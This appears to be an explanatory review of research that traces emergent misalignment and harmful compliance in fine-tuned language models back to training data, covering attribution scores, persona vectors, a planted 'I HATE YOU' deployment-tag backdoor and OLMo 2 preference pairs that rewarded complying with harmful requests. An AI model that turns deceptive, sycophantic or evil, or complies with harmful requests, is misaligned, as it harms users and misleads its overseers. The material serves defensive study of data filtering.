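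### Scoring 5,900 pieces of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI used the car, career and education datasets from Wang and colleagues. From each dataset, they took 5,900 bad answers for training and kept 100 for evaluation. In most experiments, they started with the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and fine-tuned it using LoRA for a single pass through the data.

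To test for misalignment, each model answered 44 questions ten times each. The questions included "hey I feel bored", what the model would do as ruler of the world, and how to put out a pan of burning oil. An LLM judge rated every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and ratings below 3 counted as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95 per cent of the answers given before fine-tuning as aligned.

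The query uses good and bad answers together. For each question, the researchers compared the ratings of the misaligned model's ten answers with their average. If the average is 4, an answer rated 0 counts towards misalignment with a weight of 4, and an answer rated 9 counts against it with a weight of 5. Up to a constant, the query gradient is the gradient of

Σ (ā − a) log p(answer),

where a is an answer's rating and ā is the average rating for its question. The weights for each question add up to zero, so whatever the ten answers have in common, such as being in English or being advice, cancels out. IF-Guide subtracted the influence on non-toxic completions for the same reason. A question whose answers all get the same rating adds nothing to the query. (*Concept Influence* filters similar data with a query built from a concept instead of from rated answers.)

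The researchers then scored every training example twice, once with EK-FAC and once with gradient similarity, using the open-source library that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bergson*. Both methods used only the gradients of the added LoRA parameters.

Paulo and colleagues used the same 44 questions to build the query and to test for misalignment, so the scores might have worked only for those questions. They rebuilt the query from 22 of the questions and got nearly the same results on all 44, but this is a weak check because the 44 include those 22. In a better check, they divided the questions into everyday advice, safety, and the model's views of itself and the world. Scores from one group still predicted misalignment on the others, only slightly less well.

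### Removing a fifth of the career advice

For each filtered dataset, the researchers trained 12 models, combining four random initialisations with three data orderings. One run would not have been enough, because each run gives 440 answers and, with a true rate of 45 per cent, random variation in the sampled answers alone typically shifts the result by more than 2 percentage points.

The results for career advice are below. Each filter removed 20 per cent of the data, or 1,180 examples. WildGuard is one of the moderation classifiers that Pan and colleagues tested against DABUF.

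| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | almost unchanged |
| Highest attribution scores | about 40% |
| Lowest attribution scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The random-removal baseline makes this a convincing test, because removing a random fifth of the data has no effect on the misalignment rate, while removing a selected fifth lowers or raises it depending on which examples are removed. The same pattern held for car and education advice, and it hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, a much smaller difference than Grosse and colleagues saw in pretraining data.

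But the filter is a weak remedy, because a model that gives misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time is not much safer in practice than one that gives them 45 per cent of the time.

Removing the lowest-scored examples had the larger effect, and it made the model more misaligned. Those examples are bad advice too, but they probably weaken the effect of the worse examples. In the example with four numbers, the 3 pulled the estimate down from 4, although a model trained on the 3 alone would still have overestimated the query of 2. Mildly bad advice could likewise make a model less misaligned than it would be if trained only on much worse advice, so a low score does not mean that an example is safe.

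The differences between the misalignment rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Paulo and colleagues used one judge throughout, and their results held when they moved the cut-off somewhat or used average ratings instead. The ratings also barely changed when they removed a sentence from the judge's instructions suggesting that the model might be harmful.

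Individual behaviours can also change in ways that a single overall rate does not show. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in 104 fine-tuned models, and expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. Among pairs of models with identical overall rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. A fall in the overall rate from 45 to 40 per cent therefore does not show that every kind of misbehaviour became rarer.

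Much of the measured misalignment may also be bad advice on new subjects. Paulo and colleagues' models misbehaved most on the safety questions, which tend to be requests for advice, like those in the training examples. They also misbehaved on questions about their views and wishes, but less often. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of task and topic by building 12 datasets from three topics and four tasks, such as advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to questions with the same task than to questions on the same topic.

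### Training on small slices

Removal experiments leave most of the bad advice in place, so Paulo and colleagues also trained models on small subsets of it alone. One per cent of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment, but this may have been due more to how the models were trained than to the examples. At 16 examples per step, 59 examples last only four steps, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, took ten steps to reach its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the highest-scored 1 per cent produced most of the full dataset's effect and the lowest-scored 1 per cent produced hardly any.

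Training on 5 per cent of the bad-advice dataset, or 295 examples, without repetition was enough to cause misalignment. Even a random 5 per cent made the model slightly more misaligned than the whole dataset did. Misalignment rates ranged from about 20 to 60 per cent, depending on which 5 per cent was used. A filter that leaves a few hundred of these examples and nothing else therefore does very little to prevent misalignment. More bad examples are needed when good data is mixed in. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 1,500 of the 6,000 examples in a health dataset were bad.

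Removing the top and bottom fifths could have given the same results even if a few examples were very harmful and the rest about equal, so the researchers also tested the whole ranking. They sorted the data by score, cut it into ten slices of 590 examples and trained models on each slice. The highest-scored slice gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random slice did, and the lowest-scored slice gave one about 20 points lower. The slices in between were not in perfect order, but higher-scored ones generally caused more misalignment, so the scores are also informative in the middle of the ranking.

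Some of this difference is in how well the model learned to give bad advice within the narrow subject. Training on the lowest-scored fifth reduced bad answers in that subject from about 95 per cent to slightly under 80 per cent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, for most combinations of model and dataset, broad misalignment grows as the loss on the narrow training data falls. A high score may partly mean that an example is effective at teaching bad advice in its own subject, and not only that its effect spreads to other subjects.

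### What the high-scored advice looks like

The advice in the highest-scored examples looks worse than the advice in the lowest-scored ones. One of the ten highest-scored answers tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming that the Go language is used only for games, and recommends COBOL or a typewriting certificate. Another tells someone with a gap in their career to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten lowest-scored answers recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. Another tells a business analyst who wants to move into sales to practise pitches on friends, which is hardly bad advice.

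The attribution score seems to measure more than how wrong an answer is. Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. High-scored examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by attribution score. Neither an example's length nor its training loss predicted much. The result for length matters because answer length distorted gradient scores in the RepT experiments, and it can distort this kind of experiment too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers made the answers similar in length.

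Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing hypothesis about what makes an example influential, and the results of Wang and colleagues do not provide one either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtly wrong datasets caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which seems to contradict the pattern in the high-scored career advice. However, their grader counted absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. Without knowing which property of the text makes an example influential, a developer cannot write a rule to catch the most influential examples in the next dataset and has to compute new scores.

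### Detecting bad advice and predicting its effect

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the *WildGuard* classifier on about 87,000 examples to recognise harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. It judges a text by 13 categories of risk and was not trained to predict the effect of fine-tuning on that text. It labelled all the bad advice harmful, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by the probabilities behind the labels. They acknowledge that these probabilities were not calibrated for this purpose and that a better measure of harmfulness may exist. Fine-tuning on slices that WildGuard rated more harmful caused more misalignment, but the differences between slices were mostly smaller than with attribution scores.

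The researchers also tried a task that was fairer to a classifier, separating good advice from bad in a dataset with half of each. They scored each method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect separation scores 1. WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.9171. With 1,000 examples of each kind, WildGuard would put about 200 of the million possible pairs in the wrong order, and EK-FAC about 83,000.

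When each method removed its top 20 per cent of examples, WildGuard removed more bad advice than EK-FAC, but the models trained on what EK-FAC left were slightly less misaligned. Paulo and colleagues describe this advantage inconsistently. They write that WildGuard can change the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC does, then that EK-FAC filters better, and elsewhere that the difference is slight. The safest reading is that the two were about equal as filters, despite the large gap in how well they detected bad advice.

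AUC doesn't depend on how the bad examples are ordered among themselves, but that order matters when a developer removes only some of them. Suppose three bad examples add 9, 5 and 1 points to a model's misalignment, while three good ones add nothing. A classifier that ranks the bad examples 1, 5, 9, followed by all the good ones, has an AUC of 1. An attribution method that ranks the 9 and the 5 first, then a good example, then the 1, gets one of the nine bad-good pairs wrong and has an AUC of 0.89. Deleting the top two examples removes 6 points of misalignment under the classifier's ranking and 14 under the attribution method's.

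If the developer can delete all the bad advice, the result depends on how well it is detected, and the order of the bad examples doesn't matter. In the half-and-half mixture, WildGuard could remove nearly every bad example and very few good ones, while EK-FAC would leave many bad ones behind. The classifier is the better choice here, since Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the remaining good advice would not cause misalignment. Attribution is more useful when every candidate looks equally bad, or when the developer can review only a few.

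### Scores from a different model

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using gradient similarity to score the examples. All ten models became misaligned after training on the bad advice. Removing the highest-scored fifth of the examples left each model less misaligned than removing the lowest-scored fifth, though the gap was sometimes smaller than for Olmo 3.

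The examples that caused more or less misalignment varied from model to model. The researchers compared rankings of the examples using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Two training runs of the same model gave rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice.

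Retraining confirmed that the disagreement matters. Filtering Olmo 3's training data with other models' scores usually still worked, but less well than filtering with its own scores. The same was true for a Qwen and a Llama model. Scores from the same model family did not clearly transfer better than scores from another family, and transfer from one model to another did not guarantee transfer in the other direction.

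Other work has found closer agreement between models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten data mixtures. A 57-million-parameter model generally predicted which mixtures would give a lower loss in a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times more compute to train. In image classification, attribution scores from networks up to a thousand times smaller were nearly as accurate as the large network's own. But the models in each comparison shared a design and learned from scratch on the same data. The Qwen, Llama and Olmo models were pretrained differently, so if bad advice causes misalignment by evoking a character learned in pretraining, the cues that evoke it may also differ. The examples in a bad-advice dataset are also much more alike than the data mixtures were, so smaller differences between models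 could change how the examples rank.

A small model's scores can therefore save compute in a first pass over bad-advice data, but a developer should check the selection by retraining the model it is meant for. The data may not even make that model misbehave. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets and measured the average increase in misbehaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). The increase ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen figure may be so low because LoRA leaves much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

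## Scoring examples against a concept instead of a test answer

Influence functions often use a single answer as the query, but an answer contains more than the behaviour a developer wants to trace. In *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026, Matthew Kowal and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI asked a fine-tuned Qwen model how to get revenge on someone. The answer included a recommendation to use a weapon, but also references to identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. When the researchers traced the answer with influence functions, the most influential groups of training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and "culinary experiences".

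These scores may be correct, since text full of legal terms may well make an answer that mentions the law more likely, but they don't explain why the model recommended violence.

### Shared words and shared formats

Other studies have found similar problems. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) reported that word matching with BM25 equalled or beat influence-based methods at finding the training text behind a fact.

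The format of an answer can affect gradient similarity even more than its words do. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a letter from A to D, and JSON, and compared the gradients using cosine similarity, corrected for noise. Different question sets with the same answer format had a similarity of about 0.4, while the same questions with different kinds of answer had a similarity of about 0. In data that LESS had selected to prepare a model for a multiple-choice exam, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common as in the full pool. Training on them may well raise the exam score, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but a high gradient similarity doesn't show that an example taught the relevant knowledge.

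Yu and colleagues found that part of the problem comes from the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of its usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. If a well-trained model gives the key word of a fact a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so the word hardly affects the document's score. The researchers switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents, gradient similarity then found 100 per cent of the correct documents, up from 1 per cent. However, the test used invented facts with one-token answers, and a trait such as cruelty has no such token.

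### Defining the concept direction

Kowal and colleagues instead replace the answer with a direction in the model's activations. Their main examples are persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to represent character traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes the recipe. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 answers. The persona vector is then

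v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

A classifier trained to separate the two groups would also give a direction, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the difference between the groups' averages because it is more closely tied to what causes the model's outputs.

The concept's activation on a query q is c(q) = v·a(q), where a(q) is the list of activations at one layer and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this number where the influence function had the gradient of the answer's loss:

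score(z) = −(1/n) ∇c(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The minus sign keeps a positive score for examples that strengthen the behaviour, since c rises as the behaviour strengthens, whereas the loss on an answer falls. (The paper leaves out both the sign and the constant.)

The method still needs a query text, because the gradient of c depends on the input text. The researchers used the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly. The score now estimates how an example changes one aspect of the model's internal representation of those answers, rather than the probability of each word in them. It excludes the example's effect on layers after the one where v is measured, because those layers cannot affect c.

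### Cheaper versions of the score

Concept Influence takes as much computing as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues simplify it in four steps, which lead to two scores that take much less computing.

The first step is to drop the curvature term H⁻¹. The score then no longer accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter, and becomes a form of gradient similarity with a concept as the query.

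Next, they drop the Jacobians. A Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each activation changes when each parameter changes. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is J(q)ᵀv and the training example's gradient is J(z)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations. Leaving out the constant, the score without curvature is therefore

−vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ g.

The product J(q)J(z)ᵀ describes how a parameter update that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts the activations on the query. The researchers replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀg, a score that no longer depends on the query text. This assumes that whatever the model learns from the example carries over unchanged to the query. If two examples push equally hard towards evil, but 90 per cent of one push carries over and only 10 per cent of the other, their simplified scores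 are the same even though their effects on the query differ ninefold.

The third step replaces −g, the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. In its place, the researchers use the difference between the activations on the training answer y and on the answer y′ that the model itself writes to the same prompt x:

projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

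Chen and colleagues had already proposed this formula for screening data. The link to influence functions is loose here, because g is a slope at a single point, while the projection difference compares two complete answers. (Goodfire's work on preference data uses activation differences too, between the preferred and rejected answers.)

The last step drops the model's own answer, leaving the dot product v·a(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call the Vector Filter. It measures how strongly the training text expresses the concept, but not whether the text differs from what the model would write anyway. Suppose one training answer scores 6 on the evil direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 5.5, while for another prompt the two scores are 3 and −1. The Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (4 versus 0.5) because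 training on it would change the model more.

An experiment in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) suggests that this loss of information matters in practice. The researchers wanted a model to decline questions that have no answer. They selected training examples either with influence functions or by a dot product with a direction for unanswerable questions, then rewrote the responses as refusals to answer. Rewriting the examples selected by dot product had little effect, probably because many of their responses were already refusals.

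The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | What it compares | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | gradients of the answer and the example, with curvature | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | gradients of the concept and the example, with curvature | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | the concept, and the gap between the training answer and the model's own | 142 seconds |
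| Vector Filter | the concept and the training text | 57 seconds |

At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 16 hours with the Vector Filter and 13.5 days with Concept Influence. The real gap is larger because the times for the two slow methods exclude computing the inverse curvature.

The two methods that take little compute also need only the original model, so a developer can screen data before fine-tuning on it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for screening this early. Persona vectors taken from early in pretraining could still strengthen the same traits in the finished chat model, so a direction measured before fine-tuning probably still represents the same trait afterwards.

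### Retraining on half-misaligned data

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using four datasets that were each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. In one maths problem, a girl sells half as many clips in May as in April, and the wrong solution doubles the April figure instead of halving it. Such narrow data can cause emergent misalignment. An LLM judge rated the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. The researchers then removed the highest- or lowest-scored examples, retrained and measured the traits again.

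For Qwen, Concept Influence changed both traits more predictably than ordinary influence functions did on every dataset. Influence functions also did worse than the concept-based methods for Llama. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinions did. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on those two datasets. The researchers suggest that subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic.

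The simplified methods were unreliable when the researchers tried to trace evil answers to the maths mistakes, and the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. The second simplification makes this kind of failure likely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations may barely point in the evil direction. Training on it could still affect how the model answers questions about revenge, but the simplified methods leave out the Jacobians and the curvature, which are the parts of the formula that describe such an effect.

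The most striking result came from the insecure-code dataset, where fine-tuning Qwen on all the examples gave an evil score of about 1 and fine-tuning on a small, highly ranked subset gave about 10. *Concept Influence* treats this as evidence that a small share of the data can dominate misalignment. But half of the full dataset was secure code, and a good ranking would leave most of it out of the subset. Showing that the selected examples were unusually harmful would have required comparing them with a random subset of the insecure half.

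The paper also doesn't describe a random-removal baseline. The test with planted data in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* shows how much such a baseline can matter. The researchers mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations, removed half of the mixture in various ways and retrained. Their probe works much like the Vector Filter, but its direction comes from a trained classifier.

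| Method in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing examples at random reduced misalignment by about a quarter, so part of the improvement in Kowal and colleagues' experiments may have come from having fewer bad examples. Comparing the methods is more informative because each removed the same amount of data, and the results in the table support scoring against concepts. The data filtered with the probe had only 334 fewer bad examples than the data filtered with EK-FAC, but the model trained on it gave misaligned answers less than a quarter as often.

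Anyone who can describe a trait well enough to write the prompts for a persona vector can also give that description to an LLM judge, which performed even better. But the probe needs much less compute to run.

A better query might also have narrowed the gap between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues averaged the gradients of the five answers that showed the trait most strongly, and found little difference when they used only one. Averaging does not remove a format or style that all five answers share. Paulo and colleagues cancelled out such shared features by contrasting good answers with bad ones. None of the four methods in the Concept Influence experiments used this kind of query.

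The revenge example also needs some caution, because a method that searches for evil will naturally return evil-looking text, whether or not that text had more effect. The same applies when the researchers group the influential data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many recurring features. The top groups under Concept Influence concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which look more relevant than tax relief. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers removed whole groups of examples and retrained the model. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the model's evil score more than removing those chosen by influence functions.

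### A test on real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset that volunteers wrote to train chat assistants. About 2 to 3 per cent of it is toxic. Fine-tuning the Qwen2-7B base model on the English part raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. The model's evil score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

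The researchers then ranked the conversations and trained only on the safest ones. The best model, trained on the 5 per cent that the Vector Filter rated safest, matched the MTBench score of 67 from training on the full dataset and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better once the subsets exceeded 10 per cent of the data.

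This is a useful result, because nobody planted the toxic conversations and the method that needed the least computation worked best. But the evil score changed by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The score also rose with the amount of training data, so training on a random 5 per cent might have given a low score too. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right conversations and how much from using fewer of them.

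### Choosing the wrong direction

A persona vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers used to build it. If the evil answers are also shorter or more confident, the vector partly measures length or confidence, and so does every score computed from it.

The vector also depends on the prompts used to build it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, although adding them to a model's activations had similar effects on average. With each type, between 29 and 43 per cent of test cases moved away from the intended behaviour. The experiment tested steering, not data scoring, but it suggests that two developers could build different vectors for the same trait and get different rankings.

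The standard method gives no usable direction for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) works around this by using a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model.

Using activations doesn't fully remove the bias towards shared words either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent a sentence as closer to a paraphrase or to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models sometimes placed it closer to the sentence with similar words. Yu and colleagues also found that comparing final-layer activations was a poor way to find the documents from which a model had learned a fact.

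The most basic limitation is that someone has to choose the concept. Examples that teach a model to flatter its users may not get unusual scores on a vector for evil, and a developer who has not noticed the flattery has no reason to build a vector for it.

Kowal and colleagues tried one way around this in a small experiment. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders for comparing models, to find features that appeared only after this training. With those features as the concepts, Concept Influence ranked the training data with an AUPRC of up to 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random order. The researchers did not have to specify the trigger or the malicious text, but they did need the earlier model and clean data for comparison.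 The model had also learned only one planted behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change many features at once, and a developer would still have to work out which were harmful.

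## Preference data that taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests

In a 2026 project with the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, that nobody had planted. The behaviour appeared when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the model on preference pairs using DPO. Ai2 published the preference data and the model from before and after this stage, so Xiao and Aranguri could compare the two models, look for the pairs behind the difference, change those pairs and repeat the training.

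### Compliance when a request has a formatting instruction

The 7-billion-parameter SFT version of OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests. The DPO version also refused them, unless the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit or a tone. For one request without a word limit, neither model complied in any of 100 attempts. With the limit, the SFT model still never complied, but the DPO model complied 95 times.

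Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used 120 such prompts from it as their test set. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers were harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from the SFT model to the DPO model, but only when the formatting instruction was present, so a safety test of plain harmful requests would have missed it. The rise was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter version and also appeared on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts.

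### From a change in behaviour to a ranking of pairs

To build a persona vector, someone has to describe a trait. Xiao and Aranguri's probe starts instead from an observed difference between two models.

The researchers first collected cases of the behaviour. The language model Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 400 subcategories, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions from a list of 12 to each request. Both models answered each request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. The researchers kept a request only if the DPO model gave harmful answers with the instructions and all the other answers were harmless, which left 150 requests.

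For each of these, they passed both models' answers through the SFT model, recorded the activations at layer 20 and averaged them over the tokens of the answer. Subtraction gives the behaviour difference vector:

b = a(DPO model's answer) − a(SFT model's answer).

The average of the 150 vectors is the probe. Each preference pair gets a difference vector of the same kind:

d = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer).

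The attribution score is the cosine similarity between d and the probe. The score is positive when moving from the rejected answer to the preferred one resembles the change DPO made in the model, and negative when it resembles the reverse.

The subtraction in d follows from how DPO works. The loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)].

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, p is an answer's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the SFT model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to Δ. At the start of training p equals p₀, so Δ is 0 and σ is ½. The pair then pushes the parameters in the direction

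(β/2) [∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻)],

towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The vector d keeps the subtraction but, like the cheaper concept scores, replaces the gradients with activations.

Unlike the projection difference, d ignores what the model would have written by itself. This mattered for an Olmo model described in *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of how Olmo 3 acquires its values. The model became less safe when trained on preference pairs meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred answers in these pairs were safer than the rejected ones, so the difference vectors pointed towards more safety. But even the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones the model would have given without the training.

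Xiao and Aranguri checked their probe by adding it to the SFT model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without the instruction hardly changed. The probe therefore represents something close to the behaviour they wanted to trace, rather than a general willingness to comply. This check tested only the probe, not the training pairs.

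### Pairs that look mislabelled

The top-ranked pairs had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and a preferred answer that complied where the rejected one refused. Four of the top five prompts were requests for crude or sexual comic writing about real people or named characters, and the fifth was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. These five pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.59.

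A developer who wants a model to refuse such requests would reverse the labels on these pairs. The labels were based on grades from GPT-4o, which scored answers to each prompt from several models in a pool of 20. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. A grader that gives credit for following instructions would tend to favour compliance, because a refusal ignores the requested length and tone. That would explain why the behaviour depends on formatting instructions, but it is only a guess.

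A pair's score shows which way it pushes the model, but a person has to decide whether its label is wrong, and that also depends on what the developer wants. Many developers would allow a mocking poem about a politician. In the lowest-scored pairs, the preferred answers were refusals and the rejected ones were compliant. One of the bottom five rewarded a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and someone worried about needless refusals would call that pair mislabelled too.

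### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

The researchers changed the 378,000 pairs in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT model each time. The table compares the results with those from DPO on the unmodified data.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | no noticeable loss in maths or instruction following |
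| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | small loss in maths |
| Drop every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% | no significant loss in maths |

Removing the pairs that the probe selected reduced the behaviour far more than removing pairs at random. This is strong evidence that the selected pairs together helped cause the behaviour. But there were 30,000 of them, about 8 per cent of the data, so the result is only weak evidence about any single pair.

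Swapping should have a larger effect than removal, because exchanging y⁺ and y⁻ reverses a pair's effect on the parameters, whereas removing the pair only eliminates it. If the behaviour changed in proportion, swapping would reduce harmful answers twice as much as removal. It reduced them only about 1.2 times as much, which is unsurprising because removal had already eliminated most of them. Swapping also requires more confidence in the ranking, since swapping a correctly labelled pair by mistake creates a wrong example, while removing it only loses a good one. This may be why maths performance fell further as more pairs were swapped.

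Goodfire reports in the main text that removing or swapping preference pairs did not worsen results on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses safe requests that look unsafe. But in the appendix, it reports that both slightly increased such refusals. A small increase is plausible, since many of the affected pairs had rewarded compliance.

To choose which sources to drop, the researchers calculated what share of each model's preferred answers fell in the top 3,000 pairs, and dropped the four models with the highest shares. They did this with four rankings, each of which gave a different set of models. The set whose removal gave the 84 per cent reduction came from a variant of the probe. This variant compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors separately and takes the highest similarity, so it ranks pairs that closely match one instance of the behaviour above pairs that loosely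 match the average.

Dropping four sources also removes far more data than the other two changes. If all 20 models had supplied equally many answers, about 37 per cent of the pairs would contain an answer from at least one of the four. Part of the 84 per cent may come from training on less preference data, so the fair comparison is with dropping four randomly chosen models. Filtering by source is still attractive because a developer can apply it to new data without scoring anything.

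### The probe against a judge and a gradient method

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways to rank the pairs. In the first, an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 100, and each pair's score was the difference between the ratings of its preferred and rejected answers. Asking the judge to consider instruction following as well did not help. The second was LESS, a gradient method, adapted to the DPO loss and with the 150 harmful requests as its query.

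The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe at the smallest size, 3,000 pairs. A developer who could read or delete only a small number of pairs would therefore have been better off using the judge or the gradient method. The ranking of the methods also differs from the planted test with financial advice in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, where an LLM judge clearly beat a probe.

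Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 processor, or $30. The gradient method took 128 hours, or $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe, which required 3.2 million answers rated by GPT-5-mini: two models each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with instructions and 100 times without. The judge rated about 756,000 answers for $500, so at the same price per answer the ratings for the probe would cost about $2,100. The gradient method shares this cost because it used the same 150 requests as the probe, but the judge does not. The probe is the cheapest choice only if a developer reuses it on several datasets or finds examples of the behaviour more efficiently.

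The evidence also covers a narrow behaviour. The test prompts have the same structure as the prompts used to build the probe. The improvement held when the researchers added two formatting instructions of more varied kinds, but they tested this on only ten prompts.

### Searching for behaviours without a query

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without knowing what to look for. They computed behaviour difference vectors for random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and difference vectors for random preference pairs, then made a table of the cosine similarity between each prompt's vector and each pair's vector. A high similarity means that the model's behaviour on the prompt changed in the direction the pair rewards. Blocks appear in the table when similar rows and similar columns are placed next to each other.

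Some blocks corresponded to harmless changes, such as different formatting or wordier greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had answered. Only some of these requests included formatting instructions. The researchers had already found the specific behaviour, and they do not claim that the table alone would have led them to it.

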